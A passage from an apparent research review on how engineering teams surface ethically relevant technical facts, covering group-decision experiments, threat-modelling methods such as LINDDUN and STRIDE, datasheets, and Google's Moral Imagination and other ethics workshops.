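Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had better results in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026). They asked 138 groups of three strangers to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job in a text chat. In some groups, a newer language model, GPT-5, monitored the chat and sent a message only when it judged that one would help. It could summarize the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with this help and in 32.6 percent of those without.

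Better sharing cannot explain all of the improvement in decisions. Groups without the model's help mentioned on average 1.7 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member held. Groups mentioned 2.3 when the model wrote to the whole group and 1.9 when it wrote to each member privately, and only the rise to 2.3 was statistically significant. Yet both versions led to the same number of correct decisions. Groups with the model were also much more likely to agree unanimously on a candidate, whether or not it was the best one. Since a decision counted as correct only if it was unanimous, some of the improvement may have come from groups settling their differences.

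The task was also easier in two ways. Members' facts pointed to different candidates, so the group did not begin by agreeing on the wrong one, and the instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. A workshop on a product that the whole team wants to release is more like choosing a city, because everyone leans the same way beforehand and there is no rule for scoring the options.

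### Who seems competent

A developer who does mention the cache may also lose standing for it. *Mutual Enhancement* (Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman, 1999) reported three experiments in which people rated each other more favourably when they discussed facts that both already knew. The effect was unrelated to how much they liked their partners or how similar they thought their opinions were. The paper's explanation is that hearing a familiar fact from someone else confirms that it is accurate and important, and makes both people feel knowledgeable. If this is right, people have a reason to repeat what everyone knows, and a specialist with a new fact starts at a disadvantage.

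A follow-up, *A social validation explanation for mutual enhancement*, supports that explanation. The effect appeared only when accuracy was important. In a second experiment, pairs recalled facts together and then read an outsider's message that either confirmed what they had recalled or did not. The lowest ratings came from people who had discussed unshared facts and received no confirmation. In a workshop, a second engineer who says "yes, I've seen that too" may therefore increase the developer's credibility more than a better explanation would.

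Later work casts doubt on whether speakers lose credibility because their facts are new. Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and Schulz-Hardt (2014), in *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, noticed that the people in the 1999 materials who received mostly new facts had also received mostly facts that contradicted their own preference. They separated the two effects in three experiments on hiring decisions. In the first, 183 students received a list of facts from a fictitious partner and then rated their own and the partner's knowledge and competence on a nine-point scale. The ratings averaged 5.79 when the list mostly supported the student's preferred candidate and 5.26 when it mostly went against that candidate. Familiar facts also earned higher ratings than new ones, 5.73 against 5.35. This second difference did not appear in an experiment with 227 students or in another with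 123 pairs who talked face to face, but facts that supported the student's preference earned higher ratings in both. In their written comments to the partner, students were kinder about new facts than about familiar ones.

The differences are modest, about half a point out of nine, and the ratings describe the student as well as the partner. No one in these experiments had a job title or a manager in the room, so the experiments do not test Gogoll's claim that colleagues discount a specialist for speaking outside a recognized field. They do suggest that the developer's standing depends partly on what the fact implies. A new fact that helps the launch would probably not harm the developer's standing, but the cache is bad news for everyone who wants to ship the product or has already told users that their data is gone.

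Mojzisch and colleagues also tested how people respond to feedback. Some students learned that their partner preferred the other candidate and received comments on the facts they had sent. If the partner had valued facts that supported the partner's own choice, the students planned to mention 13 percent of the supporting facts they knew and 6 percent of the opposing ones. If the partner had valued being challenged, they planned to mention 5 percent of the supporting facts and 15 percent of the opposing ones. This comparison included only a few dozen students, and the feedback made no difference when both partners preferred the same candidate. Still, a product manager who wants to be told about future caches could start by visibly welcoming the news about the current one.

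## Tests of structured reviews and prompts that ask what could go wrong

Participants in the hidden profile experiments received plainly relevant facts, but a developer who thinks of a 72-hour timer as a performance setting may not recognize its ethical relevance. Some organizations therefore use procedures in which staff ask the same questions about every part of a system, whether or not anyone expects trouble there. Researchers have tested a few of these procedures, along with codes of ethics and documents meant to help engineers notice problems on their own.

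### Ethical sensitivity

Researchers who study professions such as nursing and accounting use the term ethical sensitivity for a person's readiness to notice and deal with the ethical side of their work. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) applied the idea to engineers. Boyd's framework, based on a review of 108 studies that she also published with Katie Shilton, divides ethical sensitivity into three activities. Recognition is starting to see the ethical side of a task that had looked purely technical. Particularization is working out the details, such as who is affected, whose job it is to act and what the options are. Judgment is deciding what to do.

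In the cache example, recognition would be the developer seeing that the timer affects people who have asked the company to forget them. Particularization would include reading the privacy notice and checking which screens still show the copies. Judgment would be choosing between a shorter timer, a corrected notice and no change. People move back and forth between these activities, and a fact learned while investigating may change what they think the problem is. Gogoll's interpretive deficit is a failure of recognition, so a developer who has it may still be capable of the other two.

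Most of the studies in the review provide little evidence about that developer. Almost two thirds of those that measured recognition used surveys with short scenarios, and usually counted how many ethical issues the respondent could find. The person who writes such a scenario has already picked out the details that matter. Boyd also found that researchers nearly always treated ethical sensitivity as a fixed trait of individuals, and rarely as a skill or a feature of teams.

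### Putting questions to every part

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability studies, or HAZOPs, to find problems that nobody is already looking for. A team of engineers and operators divides the drawings of a plant into sections, such as the pipe that brings cooling water to a reactor, and states what each section should do. The team then combines a fixed list of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "part of", with properties such as flow, pressure and temperature.

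"No flow" means the cooling water stops. The team asks what could cause that, what would happen next, what would prevent it or give warning, and whether the plant needs a change. They write down the answers and move on to "less flow". An operator may know that a certain valve sticks in cold weather and think of it as a nuisance. The guide word covers anything that could stop the water, so the operator can mention the valve without first deciding that it is dangerous.

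The method is easy to apply to the software examples. If the intended function is deleting a user's data, "part of" requires the team to ask whether a request could erase some copies and leave others. "Late", which teams add when timing matters, requires them to ask how long any copy could remain. For the import function that silently drops malformed records, "less" would prompt someone to ask how fewer records could come out than went in.

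Software teams have their own version, called threat modelling. *LINDDUN privacy threat modeling* (Wuyts, 2020) bases it on four questions: what are you working on, what can go wrong, what are you going to do about it, and did you do an acceptable job? LINDDUN, developed at the Belgian university KU Leuven, is a method for answering these questions about privacy. The team first draws a data-flow diagram, which shows the software's processes and data stores, the people and outside systems that exchange data with it, and the flows between them. *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (Wuyts, 2015) describes how the team then examines each element of the diagram against seven categories of threat, using trees that break each category into more specific threats. Finally, the team decides which threats matter and what to do about them.

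The method is named after the initials of its seven categories. If the diagram shows the cache as a data store, the team might apply the categories to it as follows.

| Category | Question about the cache |
|---|---|
| Linking | Could someone connect these copies with other records about the same person? |
| Identifying | Do the copies show who the person is? |
| Non-repudiation | Could they prove something that the person would want to be able to deny? |
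| Detecting | Could an outsider work out that a certain person has an account? |
| Data disclosure | Who can read the copies, and how long does the cache keep them? |
| Unawareness | What has the company told users about the copies, and can users have them erased? |
| Non-compliance | Does keeping them break the law or the company's own policy? |

The developer can immediately answer "How long does the cache keep them?" because it is a question about configuration. The developer probably can't answer the question that soon follows, about what users have been told, so the team has a reason to call the lawyer. According to the Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, most companies think of privacy mainly in terms of data disclosure and non-compliance. A team that discussed the cache without prompts might therefore check only that outsiders cannot break into it and that the company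 has a lawful reason to use caching.

All this depends on the diagram. A developer who thinks of the cache as part of the database may draw one box for both, and then nobody asks about the cache. How the team goes through the diagram also matters. *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*, by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues, distinguishes a review that takes each element in turn from one that looks at the interactions between elements. The problem with the cache is that the deletion routine never contacts it, and a team that considered only the arrows on the diagram could easily overlook one that should have been there.

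### The share of known threats that teams miss

The best measurements are of STRIDE, Microsoft's security method, which LINDDUN resembles. Its six categories are spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested it on 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students had three 2.5-hour lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. In teams of three to five, they analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, which the researchers had documented in about 50 pages.

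In the first two years of the study, two security experts agreed in advance which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system, then checked each team's report against that list. In the third year, only one expert marked the reports, and the system was larger because the students had first added controls on who could log in and what they could do.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
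| Students | 41 | 16 |
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Average elements in the diagram | 14.3 | 47.25 |
| Average hours of work per team | 25.1 | 73.75 |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Applicable threats that the team found | 36% | 31% |

The teams were usually right about the threats they reported, but they missed about two thirds of those that applied, even with the catalogue open in front of them. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, though it also reported 15 that were wrong, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that worked longer did not find more. The researchers saw no particular threat that everybody forgot, and suspected that the catalogue's long lists, with 16 entries for information disclosure alone, overwhelmed the students.

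The teams also did not seem to realize how many threats they had missed, even when they discussed the results at their final exams. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them. This lack of awareness is a serious weakness if a company uses a completed review as proof that a system is safe. After an open discussion, people at least know that they may have forgotten something.

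The two-thirds figure covers only problems in the STRIDE catalogue, so teams probably overlook a larger share of everything that could go wrong. Professionals might do better than students, especially on a system they built themselves. But the students had more training than is usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners have had two hours at most, according to a report that Scandariato and colleagues quote.

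The third year also included a rough comparison with less structured work. Before seeing what STRIDE would show, the four teams wrote down the system's rules about who may do what. They wrote rules for creating, requesting and updating information, but none for deleting it, though deletion mattered in this system. After the STRIDE analysis, their requirements were much more thorough, covering the protection of services as well as information, limits on how long a login would last, and encryption of stored data. Scandariato and colleagues do not list deletion among the improvements. This may be because STRIDE asks what an attacker could do, and a company keeping its own users' data too long is not an attack. With four teams and no control group, the comparison is only suggestive.

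Much depends on the first step, drawing the diagram. Three of the teams in the first two years analysed the whole system. Two of them drew a single data store and one drew two, and the researchers accepted all the diagrams as correct. A correct diagram can therefore put two collections of data into one box. If a company promises different things about each collection, the team may never compare them.

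*Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (2014) describes three studies of LINDDUN that examined the correctness and completeness of its results, the time it took, and its ease of use and reliability. It reports encouraging results overall, with some room for improvement. The completeness results deserve the closest look, because Scandariato's students had trouble with a long catalogue and LINDDUN also relies on threat trees.

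Structured reviews are harder to test in working organizations because nobody has a full list of the problems they should find. Rock Stevens and colleagues came closest to such a test in a 2018 field study at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. They taught 25 of its staff a method adapted from military planning, in which people identify what their mission depends on most and then how an adversary could damage it. A month later, 20 of the 25 were using it regularly without reminders. Over 120 days, the measures the staff had designed blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and dealt with three weaknesses in public-facing servers.

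This is good evidence that a set procedure can turn what employees know into changes that last beyond the session. However, the study cannot show what the staff missed, and it had no untrained comparison group. The staff were also security specialists whose job was to find attacks. A software team reviewing its own product has other work to do, and *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a case study of five agile projects at one company that identified 21 challenges to threat modelling. Intrusion attempts also leave records that someone can count, but there is usually no record that a support agent could have read out a deleted address.

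### Codes, datasheets and news stories

Threat modelling is a way to examine a system, while other aids, of which a code of ethics is the most familiar, are meant to make people more attentive. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios on subjects such as collecting user data and being honest with a customer. Participants imagined that they were lead developers at a company. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code, while the others read that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

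The two groups did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either the students or the professionals. Leaving out the two students who seemed not to have looked at the code did not change the result.

The study tests less than its title suggests. The control group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the study compares a specific code with a general reminder. Each scenario described a dilemma and offered two courses of action, so in Boyd's terms the study measured judgment but not recognition. The code might still help someone notice a problem, though a developer who sees no ethical question in a timer has no reason to open it.

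Knowing about a real case did seem to affect the students' decisions. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only during regulators' tests. Nineteen of the students said afterwards that they had recognized the story, and none of them had chosen to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were more willing to write it (p = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference). The 19 may have differed in other ways, such as following the news more closely or already caring more about ethics. Still, a story about real consequences probably makes a stronger impression than a principle does.

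Boyd tested a different kind of aid, a document about the data an engineer is working with. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) had proposed that anyone who publishes data for machine learning should also describe how they collected it, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In July 2020, Boyd gave 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, a set of 171 photographs and a request from a fictional chain of jewellery stores for software that would recognize faces, identify repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. Boyd had deliberately chosen photographs that were mostly of men and overwhelmingly of white people. Eleven participants, picked at random, also received a datasheet. All the participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do.

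| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before any question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| When asked directly about ethical or legal issues | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference between seven of 11 and four of 12 favours the datasheet, but the groups are small. If the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

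The issues people noticed while reading are more persuasive evidence. Boyd counted six times when the datasheet prompted someone to recognize an issue. In three of those, the person was reading about something technical, such as how the publishers had selected the photographs. One participant read the section on confidentiality and dismissed it as irrelevant to the task, but later read that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them, and said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The only participant who ignored the datasheet was also the only one who never raised an issue, even when asked.

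The interviews may matter more for workshops than the datasheet does. Of the 23 people interviewed, 22 eventually named a problem, but half of those did so only after a question. Four responded to ordinary questions, such as what a model trained on these photographs would and wouldn't be useful for, and seven raised an issue only when Boyd asked directly about ethics. Boyd suggests that companies simply ask, preferably at irregular intervals, because people who face the same question at every meeting may get used to answering no.

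This is encouraging, but bias in face recognition was an easy subject to think of, because newspapers had covered it and the sessions took place during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. Cache timers don't get that kind of coverage. A developer who is asked "are there any ethical issues here?" might well say no in good faith, so asking how long the data stays in the cache would work better.

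Participants who agreed that the photographs were unbalanced also disagreed about how to balance them. Their suggestions included matching the population of the United States, the store's customers, or even the population of criminals, and using equal numbers from each group. Two considered darkening the photographs of white people, though one then gave up the idea. All four participants who suggested replacing the photographs altogether had a datasheet, which may mean that knowing where data came from makes people more confident about rejecting it.

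Zijie Wang and colleagues combined news stories with prompts in Farsight, a tool they tested in 2024. Farsight shows people news reports of related incidents while they build an application by writing instructions for a language model. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. In a study with 42 people who build such applications, those who had used Farsight were afterwards better at identifying harms without it. A tool like this supplies context knowledge, but it bases its suggestions on a description of the application. It could therefore warn that users may expect deletion to be immediate, but not that a cache delays it.

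### What a fixed list leaves out

These studies do not directly compare a structured review with an open discussion among the same kind of people, so the comparison rests partly on reasoning. A set procedure gives a dull component the same attention as an interesting one. It also gives developers a reason to share what they know before anyone has judged it important, and it spares them the awkwardness of raising a problem, because everybody has to answer the questions. In an open discussion, people mostly talk about what several of them already know.

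However, a procedure covers only the harms that its categories name. A team could carry out a LINDDUN analysis of a payment system correctly and never learn that it rounds in the company's favour, because that is not a privacy problem. The insurance company's census data would come up, since linking an address to other records is one of the categories, but the team might conclude that the data is secure and lawfully obtained and never discuss whether the prices are fair. Teams can add categories, and in some co-designed checklists the staff write the questions themselves, but they will only include harms they already have in mind. An open discussion is not limited to set categories, although it may also miss the rounding rule.

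*Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Morley and colleagues, which found that almost all ethics tools were either so flexible that a company could use them for show or so strict that they ignored the circumstances. HAZOP partly avoids this problem because its guide words don't specify what kind of harm to look for. "Less" can apply to money, medical records or cooling water. But the team must then work out for itself why a deviation matters, so it needs people who know the context. A team could sensibly use the fixed questions to collect facts such as the 72 hours, and then discuss freely what they mean for users.

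Reviewing a design early can also miss decisions made later. Scandariato's students worked from design documents, and threat modelling takes the least work at that stage because nobody has to rewrite any code. But developers often choose settings like the cache timer while writing the code, or change them months later when pages load too slowly. *Privacy threat modeling* (Wuyts, 2023) therefore ends the process with a step for reflecting and repeating. A team that reviewed only the original design might ask how long the cache on the diagram keeps its contents and learn that nobody has decided yet.

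## Reports from workshops and co-design sessions with technology staff

Ethics workshops are less structured than threat modelling, in which a team must answer the same questions about every part of its diagram, so workshop participants largely choose which facts about their system to bring up. Lange and colleagues, who developed Google's Moral Imagination programme, give the fullest account of how technology staff use that freedom. Other researchers have reported on co-design sessions, a card game and a series of training exercises. None of these researchers listed beforehand what the participants knew, so their reports are better evidence of what makes people speak than of how much they left unsaid.

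### How the Google workshops run

In their first meeting with the person who asked for a workshop, the facilitators gather material for the scenario, agree on goals, check that the team really wants to take part, and ask about relations within the team that might affect the discussion.

The scenario and the role-play are part of Reflect, the first of the workshop's three phases. The scenario is meant to disturb the engineers' usual view of their work, because ethical considerations rarely do so on an ordinary day. In an earlier paper on the programme, *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), the facilitators explain that they start by asking team members to put into words what they already believe about the ethics of their work, and do not lecture on moral principles.

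Role-play could bring out a fact like the 72-hour cache. Suppose the developers of a photo app play their own users, and one plays a woman who has deleted her account to get away from somebody. In character, she can ask her colleagues where her photos are now, even if she doesn't know about the cache, and the developer who set the timer would have to give some answer. This is a guess based on the format, but her question is the kind Gogoll would like organizations to ask about known risks.

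In the second phase, Articulate, facilitators offer words such as fairness, autonomy and dignity to people who have an intuition but cannot express it in technical language. This directly remedies the interpretive deficit, but only for people who already sense that something is wrong. In the last phase, Action, the team writes its commitments. Facilitators also ask teams whether they are solving the right problem, and a team may conclude that it should drop some of its aims.

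### Why engineers engage or withdraw

Lange watched ten workshops without taking part and interviewed facilitators and some participants. The researchers combined this material with the facilitators' notes and looked for "critical incidents", such as moments when ethical reflection took hold, stalled, or ended with one person passing responsibility to another. From these incidents they derived 24 failure modes.

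They group most of the failure modes under five dimensions of epistemic trust, by which they mean how credible practitioners find a workshop, its facilitators and its content. The table gives one failure for each dimension.

| Dimension | What participants need | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | To see a connection with their own project | The scenario is so far in the future that nobody recognizes the product |
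| Inclusivity | To be able to disagree, even as a junior | Hierarchy reproduction: senior people dominate and juniors defer |
| Agency | To regard the ethical questions as theirs | Responsibility deflection: "legal would need to weigh in" |
| Authority | To find the facilitators competent | Technical incredibility: a facilitator misunderstands the system |
| Alignment | To see ethics as part of doing the work well | Isolation from practice: the discussion never reaches the project's plans |

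Deflecting ethical concerns matters most when the relevant facts are hidden. Lange and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, who found that engineers rarely raised ethics on their own, even where they discussed technical matters openly. When prompted, they often deferred to managers or the law. A developer who says the legal department should decide about the cache may well be right. But the workshop is for one team, so the lawyer is usually absent, and the remark can end the discussion unless somebody writes down a question for the lawyer. Lange and colleagues advise facilitators to turn the discussion back to what the team controls, which here would include the length of the timer.

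Lange saw facilitators call on silent participants and get short, reluctant answers. This is a problem for Gogoll's proposal to require everyone to comment on matters outside their own field, since a developer who must say something about privacy may say as little as possible.

Some teams that worked well together still agreed too quickly, especially where disagreement carried social or professional risks. Yet the teams whose members felt most comfortable expressing their views produced the most elaborate ethical frameworks. These findings are compatible if people can like working together and still avoid contradicting each other.

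Engineers stop listening to a facilitator who misunderstands the technology, but one who understands it well may come to see it as they do. For example, a facilitator who knows why caches exist is more likely to find 72 hours of caching reasonable. One facilitator described the solution as "earning the right to push back".

### What came up at Google

Lange and colleagues describe five episodes from the workshops. Three of them come closest to direct evidence that a workshop can bring out ethically relevant facts.

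The first workshop involved experienced engineers who managed a complex networked system. Halfway through, the lead facilitator said something wrong about its architecture. Team members exchanged glances, and several visibly withdrew. A second facilitator, who knew the technology better, admitted the mistake and explained how the ethical point applied to the actual system. The engineers joined in again, and the group identified ethical risks in the system's technical dependencies. This is the programme's clearest example of technical knowledge leading to an ethical finding. The mistake may have helped, because correcting it made the group talk accurately about the architecture. Lange and colleagues do not describe the risks or say who named them, so it is unclear whether anyone had known about them before.

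In another workshop, a product team was changing much of its underlying technology and found the planned exercises rigid and irrelevant. The facilitators abandoned the plan and asked which technical challenge worried the team most. In answering, the team raised a conflict between handling more users and treating them fairly, which it "had been avoiding". Participants spent the rest of the session on this conflict and committed to revised objectives for the next development cycle.

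If the team had been avoiding the conflict, some members probably knew about it already. In that case, the workshop got people to discuss something they had kept off the agenda, which is useful but isn't the same as telling decision makers something new. The successful question was about engineering. Some of Boyd's interviewees likewise raised the problems with the photographs when asked ordinary questions about what a model would be useful for.

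In the third episode, a senior manager spoke first and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made. He also posted his reflections in the shared chat while the others were supposed to be thinking on their own. The junior members said little. The facilitators then collected written answers before the next discussion, invited juniors to speak by name, and gently interrupted the manager when he spoke for other people. By the afternoon, the junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what he had said.

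The change fits the experimental evidence in favour of recalling information before a discussion, but the facilitators did several things at once, so nobody can tell which one worked. The change was also only in whether people spoke. Lange and colleagues do not report whether the manager changed his mind or any decision, and the engineers could have trusted the facilitators completely without convincing him.

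Lange and colleagues say that the episodes illustrate their list of failures but do not prove it, and that they cannot rule out self-serving bias in the facilitators' judgments. All seven worked at Google for at least part of the research, Lange as a visiting researcher. They studied one company with its own engineering culture and have no data on teams that declined to take part. They also have not tested whether their nine design principles, such as using facilitators with both ethical and technical knowledge, prevent the failures. They report that these problems arose even among teams that had asked for a workshop, so a company that made attendance compulsory would probably see more of them.

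### Fictional products and real memories

Some sessions are not about the participants' own product. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) watched existing teams play a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* One card names a technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players then add cards for a kind of user, such as a blind user, or an unusual event, such as a swarm of locusts, and discuss the result. Three teams from two technology companies and one group of activists took part, 16 people in all. Each group played for 90 minutes, and the researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually.

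One of the company teams was working on AI-enabled hardware meant to observe and help factory workers. During the team's game, a card reading "Random Crashes" led one man to tell the others that he had worked on a robot that killed its operator. He had never told them this before, although they built physical systems and often discussed safety. One of them later called the story "really shocking".

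This is the best-documented case in these reports of someone telling colleagues an ethically relevant fact for the first time. Like the UTOPIA project's cardboard printer, the card seems to have worked by reminding someone of an experience. Widder and colleagues do not establish why he had not mentioned it before, though another participant said the team's usual audio meetings left little room for talk beyond work tasks. The robot was also easier to bring up than a cache timer, because nobody needs an explanation of why a death matters, and because the story was about an earlier project, so he did not have to criticize what his colleagues were building.

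Players said they could speak freely because the game was hypothetical. A participant from a team that reviews products for ethical problems had seen people become defensive when discussing their own work, and "very concerned about these projects showing up in a negative light". Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly but help people find colleagues who share their concerns. One player said she had learned "who my allies are in this fight". A developer who later raises an awkward fact could then have a colleague in the room who will confirm it.

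*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes 2026 training sessions that also use fictional cases. In one, a passenger gets out of a self-driving taxi at an airport, but the boot, which holds a suitcase with his medication, does not open. The app shows the normal end-of-trip screen and the car drives away. The company's software has classified the failure as a hardware fault, not an emergency for a person. Participants look for the ethical issues, relate them to seven European requirements for trustworthy AI, and choose up to eight measures from a long list.

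Like the cache timer, the way the software classifies a stuck boot is a small technical fact with ethical consequences. But participants read about it in the written case, a few lines from the sentence about the medication, so the exercise gives them practice in recognizing and responding to a problem that the case writer has already found.

Prégent and Grinbaum observed that participants often raised ethical questions on their own as they read, but struggled to move from those questions to practical measures. If this is typical, people recognize ethical issues fairly easily when somebody has presented the technical fact alongside the human need, though in a real company usually nobody has.

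*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of workshops in Montréal that did not involve a product. Twenty people from different organizations met for four three-hour sessions in early 2024. Nine were mainly researchers, six worked in industry and five were civil-society advocates. Each session began with a summary of the research literature, followed by a discussion of how to address the ethical challenges of AI. Participants wanted affected communities to have more power over decisions, and one pointed out that monthly meetings are possible only if somebody pays for childcare and travel.

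These points may be valuable for policy, but they are not implementation knowledge. The group was not examining a particular system, so even an industry participant who knew of something like the cache would have had little reason to mention it. Bringing different professions together does not bring out technical facts unless the participants have something technical to examine.

### What people notice first

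Prégent and Grinbaum also recorded that people from different professions started with different concerns. Those with a legal background quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many AI researchers and engineers began with technical robustness and safety. Technical experts sometimes spent most of their analysis on one technical problem in the scenario, which could be productive but could also lead them to overlook other concerns.

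The evidence for these observations is limited. The framework had eleven pilot sessions between April and October 2026, with 432 participants, but 250 of them were engineering students at a single event in France. Only one session, with 15 people in Serbia, was for working AI researchers and engineers. Facilitators made only informal observations, and nobody measured what the participants learned. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from people's training. A lawyer would probably think first of the cache, and an engineer of an import function that drops records. Both might miss a payment rule that rounds in the company's favour, because it works as designed and does not expose anyone's data.

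*Building an Ethics-Focused Action Plan* (Gray, Obi and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example of an engineer thinking about ethics in engineering terms. The researchers held six three-hour online workshops with 26 people. Half were practitioners and half were students with some industry experience, and the two groups met separately. Most were user interface designers, user researchers or product managers. Participants described an ethical dilemma from their own work and chose from 73 "building blocks", such as a value to define or a step to carry out with the team, which the researchers had taken from existing ethics methods. They combined their choices into an action plan, tried the plan on a different problem with a partner, and presented the result.

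One software engineer chose bugs as the ethical issue and made a plan for sorting and assigning them, meant to ensure that nobody had to go back and fix things. The engineer wanted "the perfect code", and in the engineer's experience the second attempt at a piece of code was about four times as efficient as the first. The plan was practical, but according to Gray and colleagues the engineer did not consider how uncorrected bugs would affect users or what in the organization caused them.

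This happened in a workshop on ethics, after explicit questions about ethical dilemmas, which supports Gogoll's view that prompting is not always enough. The engineer's idea was still reasonable. The bug that delayed contact tracing in England harmed people, and a good procedure for fixing bugs could protect users even if nobody using it thought about ethics. But it would not help with the cache, because the timer does what the developer intended and so would never be listed as a bug.

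A student who had worked in advertising made a plan to protect designers' creativity. After a partner criticized it, the student broadened it to cover how advertising without an ethical basis affects users. In this small example, the student recognized the issue because another participant questioned the plan.

A data scientist in the same session as the software engineer easily recognized problems. In an earlier draft of the paper, *Practitioner Trajectories of Engagement with Ethics-Focused Method Creation* (2022), Gray and colleagues say that he had eight years' experience and was uncomfortable being treated as "the de facto fairness and ethics expert". His company had tracked employees' behaviour to measure productivity, and senior managers had overridden his team without explaining why. In the workshop, he planned a rule that would stop a data project as soon as anyone discovered a potential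 harm.

The participant already knew these facts and why they mattered before he arrived, so the workshop gave him a way to work out a response. But Gray and colleagues had recruited individuals through social media and their own contacts, and the managers who had overridden him were not there. The researchers collected their data during the sessions, so they cannot show whether he proposed the rule at work or whether anyone adopted it. They report that most participants came to see they could change more at work than they had thought. This is encouraging, but the participants had not yet tried to make such changes.

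### Whose word counts

The reports complicate Gogoll's idea that specialists lose credibility when they leave their own field. In one of the companies that Widder and colleagues studied, a woman without an engineering background described doubting herself when she disagreed with an engineer: "he's an engineer, and he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong." Lange and colleagues similarly saw that when a team treated technical expertise as the main qualification for an ethical opinion, it undervalued or ignored what designers, product managers and user researchers said.

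In such a team, colleagues, at least, might easily believe the developer who knows about the cache. A support agent who says that a deleted customer's address appeared on the screen would be the one at risk of being discounted. An engineer who is confident that the deletion routine works might assume the agent was mistaken, and the team would lose a fact it could have checked in a minute. Gogoll's examples mostly concern claims that reach another department or a manager, where different people may be believed more readily. An organizer would need to know which situation applies before deciding whose contributions need protecting.

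Widder and colleagues also describe how people can dismiss a concern without disputing it, by calling it out of scope because it belongs to another team or meeting. Lack of time has a similar effect, because teams focus on the problems that seem most likely. One participant reported that some engineers dismissed ethical questions as an "edge case" that would never happen. Much implementation knowledge is about edge cases, so a team with this habit would dismiss many of the facts that an ethics workshop is supposed to find.

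Several players were more willing to speak because their managers were absent. One said that nothing in the game would affect his pay the next month. In the only company team that played with its manager, the staff said they did not censor themselves. But that team worked on ethics full time, so criticism was part of its job, and employees may be reluctant to call their manager intimidating, even in a private interview.

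### Checklists, guidebooks and commitments

Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, asked 48 practitioners to help write a fairness checklist that they would later use. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), the researchers combined interviews with repeated co-design to learn how practitioners currently dealt with fairness, what they hoped for and feared from a checklist, and how their organizations might use one.

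The sessions brought out facts about the organizations as well as about AI. In Widder and colleagues' summary, some practitioners worried that speaking up for fairness would hurt their careers or get them "labeled a troublemaker". A checklist could plausibly protect them and help them speak up, because someone who raises an issue on the list is following a procedure, even if the listeners think no better of them.

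Microsoft published the resulting checklist in 2020 and warned that completing it would not guarantee fairness. Widder and colleagues doubt that warnings are enough, because people may treat anything missing from a list as illegitimate. One of their participants said that her company's internal tools contained narrow questions, such as whether a system uses protected demographic information. Gogoll's imaginary insurance company could truthfully answer no because its pipeline never uses race as a variable, so the census data would go unnoticed.

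In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) worked with public agencies in the United States, which use AI in areas such as child welfare and criminal justice. They co-designed questions for deciding whether an agency should go ahead with a proposed AI system. The participants were agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four agencies and three advocacy groups. The questions cover the system's goals, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and models, and how the agency would govern its use.

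This group was better suited than a Google product team to combining different kinds of knowledge, because it included both people who build such systems and people who live or work with the consequences. The guidebook also starts early, when a project is still easy to drop. At that stage, though, nobody has written the code, so the developers can contribute what they know about the data but cannot report how the system behaves. Details such as a cache timer would come much later. On the project page, Kawakami and colleagues call the guidebook a first version and a work in progress. It shows which questions the participants thought agencies should ask, but not what happens when an agency asks them.

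Lange and colleagues come closest to following what happens after a session. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically left little trace. When teams wrote specific commitments into their quarterly goals or the product's requirements, the subject kept coming up in later project discussions. The evidence consists of whatever follow-up messages and conversations were available, and a team can keep discussing a subject without changing the system. Teams close to a major launch tended to postpone taking part, although a decision they make then about a default setting may reach users within days.

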